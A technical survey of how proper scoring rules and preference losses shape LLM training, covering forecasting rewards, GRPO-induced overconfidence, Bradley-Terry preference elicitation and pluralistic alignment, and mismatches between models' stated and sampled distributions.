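With little data, the report that scores best on the training set can be wrong. If a forecaster has seen three days like today and it rained on all of them, a report of 1 has the best average score on those days under every strictly proper rule. When the true chance of rain is 0.7, all three days are rainy about a third of the time.

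If the model can't represent the true distribution, the choice of scoring rule matters even with unlimited data, because strictly proper rules can rank incorrect distributions differently.

The curvature of the score affects which errors training corrects first. If the model reports q and the true probability is p, the expected score changes with q at the rate w(q)(p − q), where w is the rule's weight function. Under the Brier score, this rate is the same for a report of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05 as for a report of 0.50 when it is 0.54. Under the log score, the rate is 25 times as high for the first error as for the second. A model whose training stops early may therefore be more accurate about rare events if it was trained with the log score.

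### Five proper rewards on the same forecasting questions

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about real events and tested it on 965 others. One question asked whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. For each question, the model read news published before the forecast date, reasoned in writing and stated a probability.

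Five versions of the model were trained for 200 steps each, using Dr. GRPO with eight forecasts per question. They differed only in their reward. Two of the rewards came from the beta family: Beta(2,8), whose weight peaks at a probability of 0.125, and Beta(8,8), whose weight peaks at 0.5.

| Reward | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
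| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

For comparison, always stating 0.285, the share of test events that happened, would have given a Brier loss of 0.204. The models trained with the five rewards all improved on the untrained model, and four of them had very similar Brier losses.

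The model trained on the Beta(8,8) score did worst. That score's weight at a probability of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so predicting 0.05 instead of 0.15 barely changes the score. That probably explains the poor calibration, since most of the events didn't happen. But the model also did worse on the Beta(8,8) score than the other four trained models. It was further from the optimum that all the scores share, rather than doing better on its own score at the expense of the others.

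Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. The table shows how much each part reduced the Brier loss, as a percentage of the untrained model's loss. A negative number means the part made the forecasts worse.

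| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The log and Brier rewards both reduced the loss by about 10%, but the log-trained model gained more from lower noise and the Brier-trained model gained more from better information. The difference matters to users who can combine several forecasts, because combining them removes some of the noise. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's loss to 0.161 and the log-trained model's to 0.163.

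These results come from one training run per reward. Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of the log and Brier rewards, but didn't repeat the other three rewards. The log-trained models had a slightly lower average Brier loss (0.165 against 0.166), so the experiment doesn't show which reward gives more accurate forecasts. The difference in noise and information persisted across the repeated runs, so that finding is better supported.

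The comparison also didn't equalise computation. All the versions trained for the same number of steps, but the Beta(8,8) model generated about seven times as many tokens as the spherical one. Every version used the same learning rate, so a reward that did badly might have done better with one tuned for it.

### Why GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Dr. GRPO omits. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this step can ruin a model's calibration even when the reward is strictly proper.

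They used the log score to reward stated probabilities of random yes/no outcomes. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO taught a small model to state 0.99 for every category with a true probability above ½ and 0.01 for every category below it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. The table gives the calibration errors for GRPO and three alternatives, including PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group.

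| Method | Simulation | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy on the gene experiments was 67% or 68% with every method, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

To see the cause, suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and the model samples a group of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9.

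| Outcome | Log score of 0.7 | Log score of 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.9, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (70% of days) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Dry (30% of days) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Subtracting the mean correctly leaves the overconfident report with a negative average advantage. The report of 0.9 does slightly better on rainy days and much worse on dry ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences the same size, so the report that wins more often gets the higher average advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward when there are two samples.

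In larger groups, the division still gives the two outcomes the wrong weights. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's scores if it rains and σ₀ the standard deviation if it stays dry. Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO approximately weights rain by p/σ₁ instead of p, and dry weather by (1 − p)/σ₀ instead of 1 − p. The model therefore trains as if the chance of rain were

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

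In a large group split evenly between reports of 0.7 and 0.9, σ₁ is 0.13 and σ₀ is 0.55, so p̃ is 0.91.

The problem gets worse as training continues. When all the reports are close to q, a small change in q changes the score by an amount proportional to w(q)(1 − q) if it rains and w(q)q if it stays dry. The standard deviations have the same proportions, so w(q) cancels and

p̃/(1 − p̃) = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

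With p = 0.7, reports near 0.7 give a target of about 0.84, and reports near 0.84 give a target of about 0.92. Whenever p is above ½, the target is higher than the current reports, so they keep rising towards 1. Because w(q) cancels, replacing the log score with another smooth, strictly proper rule doesn't stop this. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found a similar bias.

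Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, with more than two outcomes, the division can sharpen the distribution, flatten it or move probability between outcomes. When they trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast real events, the division made the model's forecasts too sharp. The Brier and log scores both got worse, whichever of them was the reward, while accuracy barely changed.

### Scores that reward gathering evidence

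A forecaster who reports her beliefs honestly can still do badly because she has too little evidence. Ye and colleagues therefore divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence she didn't find, and a reporting gap, caused by misusing the evidence she has.

Their model searches a news archive before each forecast. Training with the Brier score, without the division, reduced its Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions that often had several options. To separate the two gaps, they gave the articles found before and after training to models that couldn't search. The articles found after training lowered these models' losses by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower, so most of the improvement came from better reporting of probabilities.

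Neyman studies how well different scores reward effort, using a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads. A forecaster will be scored on her prediction for one flip tomorrow. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip.

After n flips, one more flip typically moves her estimate by about √(p(1 − p))/n. Her expected score is the convex function G, so the average gain from this movement is half its square times the curvature of G:

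p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2n²).

She stops when the gain falls below c, after about

n = √( p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2c) )

flips. Doubling a score would obviously increase her effort, so Neyman first puts all the scores on the same scale. A forecaster who knows nothing and reports ½ gets 0, and one who knows p exactly averages 1 over all coins. The table shows the approximate number of flips when each costs a millionth of a point.

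| True chance of heads | Flips under the Brier score | Flips under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,730 | 1,610 |
| 0.1 | 1,040 | 1,610 |
| 0.01 | 340 | 1,610 |

The Brier score and the log score both make honest reporting optimal, but the log score gives a forecaster much more reason to investigate a rare event. For a coin with a 0.01 chance of heads, her typical error would be about 0.005 under the Brier score and half that under the log score.

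Neyman also calculates which score minimizes the average error over all coins when flips are cheap. For squared error, the boosting rule comes within 1% of the minimum and the log score within 2%. The Brier score leads to a squared error about 12% above the minimum, even though it penalizes a misreport by its squared error. If large errors matter much more than small ones, the Brier score can be close to optimal.

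The best score also depends on what kind of effort is possible. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) consider a forecaster who chooses whether to gather a fixed piece of evidence and whose score is bounded. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes a rule that maximises effort in this kind of setting, with a V-shaped G whose kink is at the forecaster's initial belief.

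Suppose a forecaster initially gives an event a probability of 0.2, and a scoring rule lets her choose between 1 point if it happens and 0.25 points if it doesn't. Without more evidence, both options are worth 0.2 points on average. Evidence that is equally likely to move her probability to 0.1 or 0.3 would raise her expected score by 0.0625. Under a Brier score that also runs from 0 to 1, the same evidence would raise it by only 0.01.

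However, this rule is not strictly proper. It reveals only whether her final belief is above or below 0.2, and a different initial belief would need a different rule. A developer who wants accurate probabilities as well as effort must therefore accept a weaker incentive to gather evidence.

### Implementation choices that can break propriety

A developer can start with a strictly proper score and lose its guarantee through details of the training code. The following choices need checking:

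- Clipping can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the code clips. Turtel and colleagues restricted each yes/no forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. This keeps the rule proper, although all reports below 0.001 now tie. Ye and colleagues show that the log score stops being proper if the code instead raises only the probability of the actual outcome to a minimum of 0.001. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.95 and a hundred others have 0.0005 each. Falsely claiming certainty then improves the expected score by about 0.05. Limiting the size of training updates is a different kind of clipping, and it did little or no harm to calibration in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

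- For stated probabilities, subtracting the group's mean reward only makes the expected update smaller, while dividing by the standard deviation changes its target. (The agreement reward for sampled answers also needs a correction to the mean.) Division can cause a further problem when a developer combines the reward with ordinary supervised training. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, it made the reward's part of the update 3.6 to 15 times too large, and accuracy was 2.5 to 3 percentage points lower than with supervised training alone. Removing the division and using a leave-one-out baseline recovered most of the loss.

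- An added penalty leaves the optimum unchanged if an optimal forecaster can avoid it completely. Ye and colleagues prove this for penalties on badly formatted answers. A penalty for moving away from a reference model generally fails this test, because an honest forecaster may have to move. Turtel and colleagues left it out for this reason. A small penalty may do little damage in practice, since Bereket and Leskovec's gene models trained with a weight of 0.001 and were still well calibrated without the division.

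- A fixed fine for a malformed answer must be worse than an honest forecast on the hardest question. Under the Brier score, an honest report of 0.5 expects −0.25. If the fine were only −0.2, the model would do better to give a malformed answer whenever the event's probability was between about 0.28 and 0.72. Turtel and colleagues set the fine at or below the worst score a valid forecast could get: −1 for the Brier and beta scores, −8 for the log score and 0 for the spherical score.

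## Eliciting the preferences of many people from comparisons

Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no correct answer, so developers show people two responses and ask which they prefer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to maximise the reward. Fitting the reward model can preserve the share of people who prefer each response, but maximising the reward usually discards this information.

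### What the Bradley-Terry loss elicits

A reward model gives each response y a number r(y). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Developers fit the rewards by minimising the log loss on people's choices. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.7, as in the rain example. A's reward must then exceed B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss therefore elicits the share of people who prefer A, even if each person makes only one choice.

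With more than two responses, the rewards may be unable to match every share. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of

Σ w(A, B) · KL(true share ‖ predicted share),

where the sum is over pairs of responses and w(A, B) is how often the data compare A with B. If some set of rewards matches every share, minimising the loss finds it. Otherwise the result is a compromise that fits the most frequently compared pairs best.

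The rewards can match every share only if the odds multiply. For example, if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. A developer can guarantee this by drawing the winning and losing responses independently from a "good" and a "bad" source, but real opinions often break the rule. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of people who each follow a Bradley-Terry model need not follow one as a group.

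Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Most people like blue best, but if the data compare all pairs equally often, red gets the highest reward because it always beats green. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

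In general, the fitted rewards rank responses by how often they win against the alternatives in the data, a measure called the Borda count. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer includes and how often. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of people. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, but if the third response makes up 4% of the alternatives instead of 2%, the first response overtakes the second, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

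### How reward maximisation discards the shares

Suppose the reward model is perfect and gives A and B a reward gap of 0.85. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always answers A, and it would do the same if only 51% of people preferred A. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(0.85/β), so

odds of answering A = reference odds × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

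| Reference model's share of A | β | Optimal share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 1 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.8% |

The policy matches the share of people who prefer each response when β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's share, and a reference model that favours B can make the policy give the majority's preferred response less than half the time.

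In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They point out that a reference model is rarely neutral between two texts, especially when one is much longer than the other. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme.

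Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces r(y) in the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward for which the policy π would be optimal. The loss is still proper for the share of people who prefer A, so if that share is 0.7, a developer can use this formula to recover it from the trained policy. But users see only the policy's samples, and with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, 99.98% of those samples are A.

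### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for an objective whose optimal samples match people's preferences. Suppose there are k possible responses with rewards r_i and probabilities π_i. They add a term R(π_i) to each reward and ask which function R makes

Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i))

highest at π_i = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j). With two responses, these are the Bradley-Terry shares. With more, they are the shares in the standard extension of the model, where people choose one response from the whole list.

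At the optimum, moving a little probability between responses can't raise the total, so the slope

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i)

must be the same for every response. At the desired shares, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. The last two terms of the slope are the derivative of πR(π), which must therefore equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

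The constants add the same amount to the objective whatever the policy, so we can drop them. The objective is then the reward minus the log-probability of the response:

E[r(y) − log π(y)] = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*),

where π* is the desired distribution and Z = Σ_j e^(r_j). As with the reference penalty, the only optimum is π = π*.

The added term is the policy's entropy, which researchers had long used with a tunable weight to encourage variety. To match preferences, the weight must be exactly 1, and the rewards must stay on the scale fitted by the Bradley-Terry loss. Doubling every reward has no effect on plain reward maximisation, but here it would change a 70% share to 84%.

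The plain objective works badly on text because almost all possible texts are nonsense. Even if a reward model rated every nonsense text of 20 tokens 100 points below a single good answer, the roughly 10⁹⁴ nonsense texts would together get about 10⁵⁰ times as much probability as that answer. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, OPT-1.3B's output became unreadable with this objective. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text, and the model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

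They therefore applied the new objective only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. To test this version, they sampled pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 at the best of three thresholds. For OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

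These are improvements, but the Llama model was still far from matching the shares. For comparison, a model that always chose a response whose proper share was 21% would have a divergence of about 1.57. The Llama responses also became more than twice as long, and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is meant to increase variety. The test compared the model with the reward model instead of with people, so it can't detect errors in the rewards.

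Later methods try to learn the distribution more directly. Yun, Kim and colleagues (*Alignment as Distribution Learning*) treat comparisons as evidence about a target language model and propose three objectives for recovering it. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Their best objective, preference distillation, matched or beat RLHF and DPO across several tasks.

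In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models instead of one. They weight the models so that, for each pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher is close to the share of people who prefer A. They measure the gap by squared error, as in the Brier loss. Each reward model then gets its own policy. If models with 70% of the weight score A higher, a developer can pick a policy at random, using the weights as probabilities, and get A 70% of the time, even if each policy always gives the response its reward model scores higher.

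They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general. However, an approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In their experiments, the trained sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model that always predicts one side.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

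Knowing every pairwise share exactly doesn't determine how many people have each response as their favourite. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would in a population where all six orders are equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second. Preference matching would give B a third of the answers in both.

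Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a similar result for people whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style. If half the people have a set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite, the average choice probability for any pair is

½σ(t) + ½σ(−t) = ½,

where t is the reward gap for the first half. This is true however strong the preferences are, so no number of anonymous pairwise choices can reveal the mixture of types.

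Their remedy is to ask each person to choose among three responses. In the A, B, C example, this would reveal whether anyone chooses B. They cite an econometric theorem that such choices determine the whole mixture of types under mild conditions, if the responses vary enough. The theorem assumes a particular form for the rewards and unlimited data.

An even split on a single pair is also ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three possible causes, which require different data to tell apart.

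| Cause of a 50/50 split | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees with herself | People who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices are noisy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The cause matters because a developer might average out noise, personalise answers for a stable split, and ask a follow-up question when people have no preference. Developers can identify stable disagreement by repeating questions, and hidden ties by offering a "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, in which each person's repeated answers were independent. Real people may remember their earlier answers, which would make disagreement look more stable than it is.

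Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices also can't identify the response with the highest average reward. They show that pairs of choices by the same person are enough to estimate how much rewards vary and partly correct DPO. If every type of person chooses on every pair of responses, the average reward can be recovered exactly. For a single type, the odds of choosing A over B are e^Δ, where Δ is that type's reward gap. Multiplying these odds across types gives the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B, which equal e raised to the sum of the gaps. A loss on the unanimous cases therefore elicits the average reward.

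However, this loss discards every case in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every DPO-style loss that finds the right policy must discard these cases. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium texts, the loss raised a Llama-3-8B policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. They suggest that fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results may be more practical, because it can use all the data.

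### How much satisfaction the missing information costs

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a developer who wants to maximise average satisfaction can fall short by relying on comparisons. It assumes that each person assigns every response a value u between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(κ(u(A) − u(B))), where κ measures how reliably choices follow values. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

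Suppose κ = 5 and there are many possible responses. About 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority choose the special one 99% of the time, while the majority choose the other one only 62% of the time. Every comparison therefore splits almost exactly 50/50, so the special response can't be identified from the data. The special response has an average value of 0.20, but a method that has to guess will nearly always pick a response with an average value of 0.08.

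The ratio here is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

which is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 5.00 for κ = 10. This limit comes from the shape of σ. Its slope is steepest when two responses are almost equally good, so weak preferences affect the votes more, relative to their strength, than strong ones do.

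Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons, so even the policy with the highest average value can't beat it, which is enough to prove the bound. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about κ when κ is large, and can grow exponentially with κ when the policy has to stay close to a reference model.

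The exponential case arises when most training comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never gives. The rewards of the other responses then mainly reflect how they compare with that response, although the policy has to choose among the others. It isn't known whether RLHF does as badly when the compared responses come from the reference model.

A model with information about its user can avoid some of this loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe two equally common types of people who prefer different responses, each valuing its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the two responses has an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite raises the average to 1. Their algorithm learns one policy from a single comparison per person and achieves Gölz and colleagues'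 bound for many overlapping groups at once. In a test using human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

### Whether a model should answer in proportion

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. Xiao and colleagues argue that it should when the answer is a matter of opinion. For example, a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that proportional answers are also more stable. If support for a response rises from just under half to just over half, a model trained with RLHF or Nash learning switches from never giving it to always giving it, while a proportional model's answers would barely change.

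Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead want the model to follow a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Nash learning approximates. The rule chooses a distribution that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. In the colour example it always chooses blue, because three people out of five prefer blue to each alternative. It mixes responses when there is no clear winner, such as when majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. If those majorities are equally large, it chooses each colour with probability one third.

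Maximal lotteries also handle near-duplicates better. Suppose people are evenly split between tea and coffee, and the model can phrase "tea" in two ways with the same reward. Preference matching would give tea two-thirds of the answers, since it treats each wording as a separate response. Under maximal lotteries, adding a duplicate doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses.

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising average reward. A person's choices reveal only differences between rewards, so the data would fit equally well if 10 were added to all of one group's rewards. That could change which group appears worst off, but not which response has the highest average reward. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem while still protecting minorities, by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best policy,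 so the added constant cancels out.

The choice between these aims can matter a great deal. In the table below, 70% of people want only A and 30% want only B. In one case everyone values their favourite at 1, and in the other the majority values A at 0.3.

| Aim | Share of A | Average value if both groups care equally | Average value if the majority cares less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match preferences | 70% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
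| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Highest average value | 100% or 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If both groups care equally, proportional answers give fewer people what they want than always answering A would, for the same reason that honest sampling lowered accuracy on Fan's problems. If the majority cares less, always answering B gives the highest average. A developer who knows only that 70% of people choose A can't tell which case applies.

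Proportional answers make the most sense when someone will see many of them, as in brainstorming or story writing. One random answer doesn't tell a user who wants a drink recommendation how preferences are split, and a user who asks what people prefer would be better served by a written "70% prefer tea". Proportional answers also express harmful or extreme preferences as often as people hold them. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population with limited loss of calibration, but someone still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. Shirali and colleagues likewise see how to combine preferences as a question for society and policymakers, and they advise against assuming that any trained policy represents what people collectively want.

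## When a model's stated distribution and its samples disagree

A scoring rule trains only the output it is applied to. Suppose a developer trains a model on two tasks about the same event, which has outcome A with probability 0.7 and outcome B with probability 0.3. The first task applies the Brier loss to the model's stated probabilities, so the best response is "A 70%, B 30%". The second rewards a single correct answer, so the best response is always A. A model that is optimal on both tasks therefore states a 70% probability for A but samples A every time.

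A common measure of such a mismatch is the total variation (TV) distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Here it is 0.3.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found this mismatch in GPT-4o. They asked it to draw A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. This was an easy test of description because the prompt already contained the numbers.

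Raising the sampling temperature T can't fix a mismatch this large. Sampling at temperature T divides the gap between the two options' logits by T, so the odds become e^(gap/T). On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, the gap was more than 14. A gap of 14 needs a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split, but the highest setting available was 2. At that setting, the less likely option would come up about once in a thousand calls.

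### Three ways to read a distribution

Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated distributions can each describe a whole distribution, but they measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | the chance that the model's next token is each option's letter | depends on the order and labels of the options |
| Repeated sampling | how often users would get each answer | needs many calls |
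| Stated distribution | the estimate that the model writes when asked for one | need not match the answers that users get |

If the answer is a single letter and the temperature is 1, token probabilities give the sampling distribution exactly. They are less useful when the model reasons before it answers, since the first token is then part of the reasoning. Repeated sampling works for any kind of answer, but 100 samples leave a standard error of about 0.05 on a share of 0.7.

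A model can also write a sequence of samples in one response. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a model's token probabilities for a coin flip were miscalibrated, while a sequence of 30 flips and a stated distribution did not have this problem. In a sequence, the model can condition each flip on the earlier ones to balance the results, which it can't do across separate calls.

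Stated distributions are the most practical choice when there are many options. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models for travellers' preferences among 300 airports and judged the other two methods infeasible at that scale. Each model's most likely destinations stabilised after a few repeated requests. But Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five airports less than 13% of the time. They can't all have been right, so a model's consistency across requests is no evidence that its estimate is accurate.

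### What opinion surveys show

Surveys are a better test of description, because the model has to supply the numbers itself. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of polls by the Pew Research Center. They asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people, each described by six attributes such as age, sex and party. The pooled answers had an average TV distance of 0.46 from the real ones. When GPT-4o was instead asked in a single request for the distribution of public opinion, the distribution it gave had a distance of 0.22.

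When asked the same question 50 times, 57% of the simulated people gave the same answer every time. Repetition isn't wrong in itself, since a real person would often do the same. But each simulated person was described by six attributes that fit many people, who disagree with each other, and the model answered as one typical member of that group. Shuffling the options and rewording the question on each call reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

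In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared three models' stated distributions with their token probabilities on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They measured spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely. The human answers averaged 0.77. Token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51, and stated distributions were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87.

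For all three models, stated distributions were closer than sampled ones to the human distributions, mainly because their spread was more realistic. The two methods' most likely answers were about equally accurate, though they differed on 37% of questions. The flatness of the stated distributions also produced some odd matches. One model's stated opinions matched Mongolia's better than those of almost any other country, apparently because Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform too.

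Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions so that the mixture's most likely answer usually matches the model's own answer. Averaged over six models and three other datasets, this raised agreement from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the TV distance from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. The stated distribution is therefore better for estimating what people think, while sampling is better for predicting what the model will answer.

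### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has learned only to predict text, while a post-trained model has also learned to follow instructions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. For the sampled distributions, each model gave free-text answers as if in an interview, and another model sorted them into the survey's four options. The table shows the average TV distance from the human answers, for the public as a whole and six groups within it.

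| Model | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Base models were much better when sampled, and post-trained models were better at stating a distribution in two of the three pairs. However, the base models' samples were hardly better than giving all four options equal probability, which would have scored 0.271. They beat that baseline clearly on a measure that gives credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable post-trained model, had the lowest error for a stated distribution, at 0.142.

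Samples from base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while samples from post-trained models roughly doubled them.

Jang and colleagues measured how sampling worsened during the training of OLMo-2, using the copies its developers released after each stage. They asked each copy to sample from five simple distributions, such as a fair coin. The average TV distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The distance rose during supervised fine-tuning, which uses the log loss, so reward maximisation can't be the only cause. A likely explanation is that the example responses seldom include several answers to the same prompt in realistic proportions. If the data nearly always contain one answer, a proper loss elicits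 a concentrated distribution.

### Fine-tuning on known distributions

A developer who knows the right distribution can train a model to sample from it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) used two methods to fine-tune 12 models on requests for one random number from a named distribution.

Suppose the target distribution gives 12 a probability of 0.2, 15 a probability of 0.1 and 20 a probability of 0.7, and the model writes one digit per token. The "soft" method trains the model to give "1" a probability of 0.3 as the first digit. After a "1", it trains the model to give "2" a probability of two thirds and "5" one third. The "hard" method draws a number from the target, such as 20, and trains the model to write it. Both methods use a form of the log loss and have the same optimum, but each hard example contains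 only one draw, so the main runs used about ten times as many updates for the hard method.

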